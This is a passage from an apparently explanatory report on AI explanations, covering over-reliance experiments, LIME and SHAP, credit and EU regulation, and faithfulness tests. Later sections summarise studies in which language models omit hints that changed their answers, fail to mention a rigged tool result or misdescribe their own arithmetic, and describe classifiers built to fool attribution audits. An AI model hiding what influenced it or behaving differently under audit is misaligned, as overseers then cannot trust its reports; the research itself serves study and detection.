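The danger is greater when someone wants the explanation to mislead. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people judged news headlines. A model labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and in some cases gave reasons. Wrong labels with deceptive reasons changed people's beliefs more than wrong labels alone, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People found explanations less credible when the logic was faulty, but this again protects them only from deception that is poorly reasoned.

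### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Explanations do help in some experiments, and whether they help may depend on how much work it takes to check an answer. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person verify the model's answer. Most explanations describe what influenced the model, so a person who wants to know whether the answer is right still has to solve the problem herself.

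If a model claims that a maze has its exit at a certain door, a person can confirm this only by finding a way through. A route drawn by the model makes the claim easier to check, because she only has to see whether the line crosses a wall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five maze studies with 731 people. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. They made little difference in easier mazes, since people could find the exit without them. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

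These results fit the view that people weigh the effort of checking against the possible benefit. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's outputs are wrong and each undetected mistake takes the user 40 minutes to repair. A check that always finds the mistake saves her an average of 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes per output. If checking means redoing a ten-minute task, she saves time by accepting every output. An explanation makes checking worthwhile only if she can understand it and finish the check in less than two minutes.

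The same reasoning suggests that better explanations won't give reviewers a reason to check the model's decisions. A loan officer who accepts a wrong refusal may lose nothing, because the mistake harms the applicant. The officer then has little reason to spend even one minute checking. An operator would have to give reviewers time to check and some reward for finding mistakes.

Whether an explanation makes checking easier also depends on the kind of mistake. If the refused applicant's attribution includes missed payments that belong to someone else, she or a loan officer can discover this from her bank statements in a few minutes. But neither can tell from the attribution whether the model gives missed payments the right weight, or whether she would repay the loan.

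This may help explain why attributions do so little in the pooled results. In many experiments, people predict something they can't look up, such as a person's income or whether a borrower will repay, and a list of weights doesn't give them a way to check the answer. A person can, however, check a cited document, a line of program code or a step in a calculation against something outside the model. Romeo and Conti likewise recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the output independently, because studies have found that people who put more effort into checking accept fewer wrong recommendations.

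### Answering before the model does

Another approach changes when people see the model's answer. If they see it immediately, it can become an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three alternatives, which they call cognitive forcing functions, with 199 people. One made people decide before they saw the model's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

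The three devices together reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thought. In their loan experiment, which did not use forcing devices, Cau and Spano found no similar difference in accuracy between personalities.

The apartment experiments offer some support. In the third, people gave one estimate before they saw the model and another afterwards. Those who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes on the odd apartments better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people may have noticed the surplus bathrooms because they looked at the apartment before the figures could distract them. This comparison is between separate experiments, so it is only suggestive.

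Committing first doesn't always make people more critical, however. Cau and Spano cite warnings from several studies that improvements in accuracy may come from people moving closer to the model's answers, including its wrong ones. Committing first also takes longer. A radiologist who has to read every scan before seeing the model's answer may catch more of its mistakes, but the model then saves the hospital no time.

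### Professionals who learned their own limits

The strongest recent results in favour of explanations come from studies of professionals, and they concern a different decision, whether to make a prediction oneself or leave it to a model. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which people made this choice case by case, without seeing the model's prediction first. Some participants were first given charts and examples showing how each feature generally affected the model's predictions.

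In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments. Agents who had seen the explanations got much better results than the others and left more of the cases to the model (54 per cent, compared with 41 per cent).

| Who made the predictions | Average error |
|---|---|
| Agents and model, without explanations | €335,426 |
| Agents and model, with explanations | €183,929 |
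| The model alone | €113,524 |
| Whichever was better in each case | €92,450 |

The explanations made the agents better at judging their own ability, but not at predicting prices. The agents became less overconfident and left more of the cases they would have predicted badly to the model. In some cases, they had to choose between predicting the price themselves and leaving it to the model before they saw any details of the apartment. They couldn't pick the cases that suited them, and the explanations didn't improve their own predictions.

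The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, in which 200 people who worked in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers would repay. Participants overestimated their own accuracy by an average of 11.8 percentage points without explanations and 4.2 points with them. Their confidence fell more on loans that people generally found hard to predict than on easy ones. The share of correct predictions rose from 63.2 to 66 per cent. Explanations improved self-assessment only when they showed people that the model reasoned differently from them.

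These benefits are real, and accuracy is a fair measure of them because the question was who should do the task. But the explanations worked by making people trust themselves less and leave more to the model. This helped the estate agents because the model was much better at the task than they were, and they would have done better still by leaving every case to it. If a model has a hidden fault, the same loss of confidence could lead people to hand over exactly the cases they should have handled themselves. Neither experiment tested this or required anyone to recognise a wrong output.

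### From short tests to daily work

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks that take less than an hour, often with people recruited online. Experts may do better or worse than these participants. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, so experiments with crowdworkers could underestimate what professionals gain. But professionals also work under pressure, and Romeo and Conti report earlier reviews in which heavy workloads and lack of time made people check less.

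Few of the experiments last long enough for people to become familiar with a model. A doctor who uses one for a year may learn which of its explanations to distrust, or she may stop reading them. Haag excluded studies in which people received explanations only after completing a task, to keep the remaining studies comparable, so his average doesn't show whether explanations can teach people to make better decisions later.

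The experiments also contain far more mistakes than a good model makes. If a model is wrong once in 100 cases, about 60 per cent of people who look at 50 cases will never see a mistake (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), so researchers plant mistakes or select difficult cases. Participants who keep seeing errors may stay more alert than a reviewer who has approved 500 correct outputs. An earlier review that Romeo and Conti discuss found that people trust accurate systems more and so check them less. Over-reliance on a very accurate model could therefore be worse in practice than in these tests.

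Most of the experiments also count every mistake equally, whereas a hospital cares most about the few that could kill a patient. None of the participants could hurt anyone. People might take more care when a life is at stake, but these experiments can't show how much more. A hospital or bank could find out by adding cases with known mistakes to reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many of the mistakes they reject with and without explanations. It would need safeguards so that no real patient or applicant is affected.

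## What developers, operators and regulators use explanations for

In the experiments on over-reliance, a person saw an explanation just before accepting or rejecting an output. Companies use many of their explanations for other purposes. Engineers read them while building a model, and some banks produce them mainly because a regulator will ask for them.

### Engineers checking their own models

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). About 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. The others described how their organisations used explanations of single outputs. Most of the people who read these explanations were engineers, who wanted to know before release whether a model relied on sensible inputs. Of the eight uses the paper describes in detail, five were for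 engineers, one each was for loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators, and none was for the person affected.

One firm in the study helped banks explain their credit models. A bank's data scientists first trained a model to the accuracy they wanted, and risk analysts stress-tested it. The firm then produced attributions, and the analysts checked that the model used the features a person would use. Loan officers could see the attributions, and customer support staff could use them to answer questions. Applicants didn't see them, though the firm hoped to change that.

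Engineers at another company discovered that their detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. One of the company's remedies was to train a separate model for each sign it wanted to detect, such as closed eyes or a yawn, and combine the results in a simple model. But the engineers could only study marked images one video at a time, and averaging the marks over 100 million frames gave them no useful information.

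The organisations kept explanations internal for practical reasons. Some explanations took too long to compute, and some could reveal private training data. An insurer wanted to tell each driver which past drivers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was slow and often picked out the same unusual drivers for everyone.

Explanations also often contradicted experts, whose judgement most organisations treated as the standard. The credit firm found that LIME's results clashed with human intuition, unlike those of its preferred method. Choosing a tool because its explanations match intuition is risky, because an engineer who discards explanations that look wrong may discard the ones that reveal a fault, such as the asthma rule.

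Some of the data scientists without tools wanted explanations to help with monitoring. They could already measure how far each input had drifted since training, but they wanted to know which drifting inputs had a large effect on the model. Such an explanation helps the operator decide which alarm to investigate first.

### Banks and hospitals since 2025

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals, most of them in Europe, between April and November 2025. The participants ranked accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system. One said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly". A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability would not get approval.

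Explanations also had to persuade colleagues. One participant showed SHAP charts to a business team that was used to the fixed weights of simpler models. The team couldn't understand the charts, so the participant had to sort the effects by hand into plain categories, such as inputs that raise the score and inputs that lower it. Another participant used language models to put SHAP values into words. A third warned that a language model's explanation may have little to do with the actual input, so someone has to keep checking it.

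The participant who had struggled with the SHAP charts worked on a project in Asia that used unusual data, such as app logins and cash withdrawals, to pre-approve customers for credit cards. The bank's credit card base grew by 40 per cent, and its losses stayed within the risk it was willing to accept. Another participant said that supervisors in the region rarely asked how a model worked. These accounts suggest that banks explain models partly because someone with power over the banks insists. But they come from a preprint of a small study, and Evite and colleagues did no statistical analysis of the rankings.

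Górski reports that the financial institutions surveyed consider explainable AI a high priority. An institution can hold that view and still rank accuracy and compliance higher.

The evidence from hospitals is more limited. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test of a prototype that gave shift planners advice with explanations. Eleven participants found the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the advice. Three complained of too much information, and a few never noticed the explanations. These comments don't show whether the planners could tell good advice from bad.

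In a survey described in *Position* (2026), about three-quarters of researchers and practitioners said that explanation methods had helped them. But 44.1 per cent said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, so some of those who reported a benefit may have been mistaken.

### Data scientists who misread their charts

If debugging is the main use of explanations, it matters whether engineers can find bugs with them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted common faults in census data, trained models on it and gave the results to 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six used a readable model made of separate curves, like the pneumonia model, and the other five used SHAP with an opaque model. All 11 received a tutorial and could explore the data and charts themselves.

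To create one of the faults, the researchers changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values. The charts then showed a sharp rise in predicted income at exactly 38.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model used today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
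| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| The same information entered as two features | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

The researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, yet participants noticed an average of only 2.5 of the six problems. Their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

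The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw false charts that showed the least important features as the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, so they did read the charts to some extent, but they were no less willing to put the model into use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready for use than not. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the scores meant in an explanation of a single prediction.

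People read the readable model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, which supports Rudin's preference for such models. People with more machine learning experience were more reluctant to use the model.

Every participant had an explanation tool, so the results don't show whether people would have found more faults without one. The 11 participants had never worked with this model, and most hardly knew the data. An engineer who has spent months on a project might recognise a strange result more easily. The study does show that giving data scientists a popular tool and a tutorial doesn't ensure they will use the tool to question a model.

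### A false cue that nobody suspected

Kaur and colleagues asked people about the features that contained the faults, but an engineer debugging a real system may not know where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that situation with models that relied on a false cue, something in the training images that appeared alongside the right answer but had nothing to do with the task.

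For example, one model estimated the maturity of bones from X-rays of hands. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to associate the tag with that group. Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the cue instead of the tag. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers added it to images the model had placed in other groups and counted how often the answer changed to the group associated with the cue. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue.

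When an image contained the tag, attributions from a faulty model usually marked it, but attributions from a sound model that ignored the tag often marked it too. Attributions couldn't mark the tag in images that lacked it. Three of the four attribution methods produced somewhat different pictures for faulty and sound bone models, but an engineer who has only one model can't make that comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on blur.

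The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Only some of the participants were warned about possible false cues. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
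|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attributions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were less keen on the faulty model than people who saw only predictions, but their median answer was still in the middle of the scale. Groups clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had both the warning and the scores for named concepts. These scores measure how much an output depends on a concept the user has chosen, so they can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of.

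An engineer who already suspects that the model relies on the tag can test this without an explanation by pasting the tag onto other images. Explanations would be most useful when she has no such suspicion, but they performed worst in that situation.

Unlike asthma in the pneumonia data, a blurred background isn't a named input that someone can find by reading a list. Adebayo and colleagues tested only image classifiers and don't claim that the result holds for other kinds of data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown cues, and argues that some explanations may.

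### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some explanations compulsory. Four of its articles set out separate duties to explain and to monitor "high-risk" systems.

| Article | Who must act | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Make the system clear enough for operators to interpret its output and use it properly, and supply instructions that cover its accuracy, known risks and limits |
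| 14 | Developer and operator | Enable people to oversee the system, override its output and stop it |
| 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| 86 | Operator | Give affected persons, on request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements |

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any features of the system that help to explain its output, but it doesn't require an attribution for every output. The instructions must also cover matters that an explanation of a single output wouldn't contain, such as how well the system works for particular groups.

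Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article mentions tools for interpreting outputs and requires that the people in charge can remain aware of automation bias. A warning alone is a weak remedy. In the experiments, people accepted fewer wrong outputs when they could easily check the system's answer or had to decide before seeing it, but the article requires neither.

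Article 86 covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person and that she believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

Most of these rules have yet to be tested in practice. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include those in Articles 13 and 14. Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter, but they also concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before the new dates.

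### Reasons for refusing credit

An applicant in the EU already has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. If the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the applicant has agreed to it, she can give her point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

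The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, a kind of counterfactual. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

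Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. But official comments on the rule say that the lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against her, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The applicant might therefore receive a letter that mentions only missed payments and length of employment.

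The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, stated in 2022 that lenders must give these reasons even if they use complex algorithms. The bureau can withdraw that guidance, but only Congress can repeal the duty itself, because it is in the Act.

A letter like this gives the applicant much less information than a full attribution would, but it may be enough for her to notice that the missed payments aren't hers. Górski notes that an explanation might also show that a model discriminates by age, and the applicant could then use it as an argument in court. The legal duties therefore serve much the same interest as Vredenburgh's moral right to explanation, which is being able to respond to a decision.

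### What financial supervisors ask for

On 25 May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, published guidance on supervising AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding tools that cover every type of AI, including agents, throughout a system's life.

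IOSCO includes explainability among its principles, but much of its advice concerns control. According to a legal bulletin published on Mondaq, IOSCO asks supervisors to consider whether a person would detect a problem and be able to fix it before it does harm. IOSCO also distinguishes four levels of human involvement. At the first and strictest level, the system can't act alone, and a person decides whether to use its output. At the second, the system acts only if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person objects, and at the fourth, it acts without human involvement.

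A bank could give its loan officers the same attribution at each of the first three levels, but the protection would differ. If an officer is too busy to look at a case, nothing happens at the second level, but the refusal goes out at the third.

IOSCO also recognises that having a person present does not guarantee effective oversight. It warns of automation bias and tells firms to consider whether overseers understand the system's design and limits well enough. If a system is hard to interpret, it says, a firm may fail to notice unintended behaviour or find the cause of an incident. The firm remains responsible for its services whatever technology it uses.

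### Whether these duties have reduced harm

Duties to give reasons and duties to monitor protect people in different ways. The refused applicant can use the bank's reasons to demand a correction, but the bank can't learn from her letter how many other files contain the same mistake. Through the monitoring required by Article 72, the developer might discover that the model overstates risk in her district at several banks. That could prevent future wrong refusals, including those of people who would never have complained, but the article doesn't entitle her to a new decision.

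A bank that keeps a record of successful challenges to its credit refusals might find errors that affect other applicants. Suppose it reverses 30 refusals in a year after applicants dispute the reasons, and 25 of them involved records from the same credit bureau. The bank then has grounds to check that bureau's other records. This works only if applicants receive reasons specific enough to dispute, and if someone at the bank reviews the challenges together.

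There is little evidence that either kind of duty has reduced harm. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to make AI responsible, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The review found that companies have adopted more tools and guidelines, but interviews can't show how many wrong refusals or missed diagnoses these prevented. Deng and colleagues want regulators to put real accountability ahead of procedural compliance.

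*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports experiments on what developers do when a policy tells them to explain a model to its users. In the first, 98 per cent of the solutions marked parts of the classified image, but often did not say how to interpret the marks. Most participants also supplied technical information about the model's training and tests. They generally used whatever methods standard software offered. An inspector who checked only that an explanation existed might well have accepted their work. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* warns about this kind of "box-ticking".

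The evidence for monitoring is better, but it concerns the practice of monitoring rather than a legal duty to monitor. Researchers discovered the failures of Epic's sepsis model, and the bias in the algorithm that selected patients for extra help, by comparing the systems' scores with patients' outcomes. No law required the developers to make either comparison. The second comparison led to better scores, but the study did not measure whether patients became healthier.

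The law makes a direct test difficult. Nobody can yet compare harms before and after the AI Act's high-risk duties, because those duties have been postponed. The American duty to give reasons is old enough to study, but it applies to lenders nationwide, so there is no obvious comparison group. Regulators could still ask banks how many refusals they reverse after giving reasons, and how many faults their monitoring finds before a customer complains. IOSCO has begun collecting information from firms and others through a survey that closed on 26 June 2026. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) lists the survey's subjects as governance, disclosure, record-keeping and reporting, so the survey may reveal more about what firms do than about whether their customers are safer.

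## Do explanations describe what the model actually did?

Suppose a bank writes to an applicant that it refused her loan because of missed payments. If its model actually relied on her postcode, the letter misleads her, the loan officer and any regulator who reads it. They cannot tell this from the letter alone, because a false explanation can be as clear and plausible as a true one. Researchers therefore test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually did. They might change an input, a sentence in the prompt or part of the model itself, then check whether the explanation fits what happens.

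### How LIME and SHAP assign credit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). To explain a refusal, the program makes many altered copies of the application, with other incomes, other lengths of employment and so on, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple formula to these predictions, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and copies that closely resemble the real application count for more. The weights in the formula are the explanation. LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

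L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f, πₓ gives more importance to copies close to the applicant x, and Ω penalises complicated formulas.

The weights depend on how much the copies can differ from the applicant. Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.30 for anyone who earns less than €30,000 and 0.10 for everyone else, and the applicant earns €25,000. If the copies' incomes differ from hers by at most €3,000, the prediction never changes and income gets no weight. If they differ by up to €15,000, some cross the threshold and income gets a large weight. Both formulas describe the model fairly within their range, but she would conclude from the first that income didn't matter and from the second that it did. The copies are also random, so two runs on the same application can produce different weights.

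SHAP avoids the choice of a neighbourhood. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, M is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction for a person when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

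With two inputs there are only two orders. Suppose the model makes these predictions:

| What is known about the applicant | Expected default risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 |
| Missed payments | 0.20 |
| Short employment | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.30 |

If missed payments come first, they add 0.08 and short employment then adds 0.10. In the other order, short employment adds 0.02 and missed payments then add 0.16. The averages are 0.12 for missed payments and 0.06 for short employment, which add up to the gap of 0.18. But short employment adds 0.02 for someone with an unknown payment record and 0.10 for someone with missed payments, so its average of 0.06 is wrong for both.

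The number of sets doubles with each extra input. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion sets, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

SHAP also requires a choice about how to fill in the inputs that are not in S. Suppose a model ignores postcodes and predicts a risk of 0.30 for people with missed payments and 0.10 for everyone else. Half the applicants have missed payments and live in the north of the city, while the other half have none and live in the south. One version of SHAP fills in the inputs outside S from all applicants. For a northern applicant with missed payments, it gives missed payments a share of 0.10 and postcode a share of zero. Another version uses only applicants who match her on the inputs in S. Living in the north then implies having missed payments, so each input gets 0.05.

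The second version assigns importance to an input the model never uses. The first version avoids that mistake, but only by running the model on people who don't exist, such as southerners with missed payments. Both versions are correctly called SHAP, so a bank accused of using postcodes could publish either set of figures under that name.

### Explanations that barely depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple test for saliency maps, which mark the areas of an image that are important to a model's decision. The test replaces a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that reflects what it learned should change too.

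Some methods passed, including plain gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Their pictures changed quickly as the model was randomised. But pictures from a method called guided backpropagation still showed neat outlines of the object, and hardly changed until the randomisation reached the early layers. Adebayo and colleagues found that such pictures looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A doctor might be reassured by a picture that traces the edge of a lung, even though it would look much the same if the model had learned nothing about lungs.

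A method that passes this test may still be wrong, because the test only shows that the method's pictures depend on the weights. Failing the test is also less conclusive than it first seemed. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the untouched early layers still carry a good deal of information about the image, so even a faithful picture might keep some of the image's structure. Other researchers have since proposed repaired versions of the test, but the broader worry remains. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider attribution useful for debugging and initial audits but insufficient where someone needs to know what the model computed.

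Someone can also design a model to mislead these methods. LIME and some versions of SHAP query a model with artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that could distinguish the two. The classifiers discriminated by race on real cases but used a harmless input on artificial ones, and the explanations mostly pointed to the harmless input. An inspector who relied on attributions would probably have passed these models. An outcome audit would have been more likely to catch them, because it uses the models' decisions about real people.

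### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Explanation methods also disagree with each other, even when nobody is trying to mislead. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on tables, text and images, and found that they often disagreed. They used measures such as what proportion of the most important inputs two methods had in common, whether the methods ranked those inputs in the same order, and whether they agreed on which inputs raised or lowered the score. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met the problem in their work, and many dealt with it by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

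The tests used to judge which explanation method is faithful also conflict. Two common tests remove inputs and measure how far the model's score falls. *Sufficiency* keeps only the inputs named in the explanation, and a small fall suggests that the explanation is faithful. *Comprehensiveness* removes the named inputs and keeps the rest, and a large fall suggests that the explanation is faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

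This can happen in a loan decision. Suppose the model predicts a default risk of 0.30 for an applicant with missed payments, short employment and a large loan. Short employment matters mainly when the loan is large, but the bank can name only one reason.

| Reason named | Risk with only this input | Risk with everything except this input |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Short employment | 0.14 | 0.22 |

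Missed payments score better on sufficiency, because on their own they keep the risk at 0.22. Short employment scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the risk by 0.08, compared with only 0.02 for missed payments. Both results are correct. Missed payments come closest to producing the refusal by themselves, but a longer time in the job would have done more to prevent it than a clean payment record.

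Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which comparisons would test that claim and how to combine the results. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. One US bank has proposed choosing the reasons by ranking fixed-length lists of them by average contribution, using a version of the Shapley method. The law and the purpose of the notice support some choices in that procedure but leave others open. The bank therefore can't defend its reasons on mathematical grounds alone, and also has to argue that the procedure is a sound way to answer the question a refused applicant is entitled to ask.

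Attribution has improved since 2018, mostly through better calculation and clearer definitions. Lundberg and colleagues published a way to compute exact SHAP values in reasonable time for models built from decision trees, which are common in lending. Researchers have also identified the choices that make methods differ, including how each method removes an input and what it uses as a reference. A bank can now state those choices and check whether its conclusion holds under different ones. The disagreement between methods hardly matters if missed payments rank first under every reasonable set of choices. But if the postcode appears under one set and disappears under another, attribution alone won't show whether it affected the decision.

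### Whether models mention what influenced them

Researchers often check a language model's written reasoning with a hint test. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

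Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 50 out of 200, or 25 per cent. The other 800 questions are excluded because there was no influence to report. A few of the switches would have happened without the hint, since models don't always give the same answer twice. If the model switched to each of the other wrong answers about 10 times, then about 10 of the 200 switches were probably chance, and the corrected rate is 50 out of 190, or 26 per cent.

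Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They either had the user suggest a wrong answer or rearranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always the first option. These cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported an answer the cue had favoured, only one mentioned the cue. The rest gave other reasons, some of them quite persuasive.

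*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested two models that, unlike those above, were trained to reason at length before answering. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern in the examples and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the hint presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned it 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

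Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it omitted the hint, so it wasn't leaving the hint out to save space. More of the usual training, which rewards right answers, made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one.

Planted hints are unusual, and a model can use one without writing anything down, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of what a model writes about its reasoning is false. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, looked for the problem without hints. It used pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and the same question with the places reversed. A model that answers yes to both and defends each answer with different facts is probably inventing reasons for an answer it would have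 given anyway. The rate of such contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini but 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. That is reassuring about Claude's consistency, but the method misses any hidden influence that doesn't make the two answers contradict each other.

All of these models are at least a year old, so their rates are a poor guide to the models of 2026. Training that changes how models reason could have raised or lowered them. But the problem has not disappeared. In the test with the rigged calculator, Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model, did not mention that the tool's result differed from its own. This is the same kind of omission, and it happened without a planted hint about the answer, though one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

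A mention of an influence is therefore stronger evidence than an omission. If a model writes that it is choosing A because a professor recommended it, a reader has good reason to suspect the professor's influence and can test it by removing the recommendation from the prompt. If the reasoning doesn't mention the professor, the reader learns very little. Such omissions matter less when a monitor reads the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, because the monitor can be useful without an account of every influence.

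### A sum explained the wrong way

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) compared a model's account of its own work with its internal activity. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The model's activations suggested that it used two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the answer, while the other worked out that the last digit was 5 because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. Combining the two gave 95.

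When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic thinks the model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe how they add, and learned to do addition from a different part of its training. The explanation is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't appear to be the method the model used.

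This case shows why a right answer and a sound argument are poor evidence that an explanation is faithful, since a teacher would give this explanation full marks. The mistake harms no one, and the case doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

Anthropic's own account of the sum also needs checking, because the researchers traced the two paths through a substitute model built from more readable parts. They then altered activations in the original model to see whether the predicted effects followed. Anthropic reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even then captured only part of what the model did.

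### Whether most neurons have one meaning

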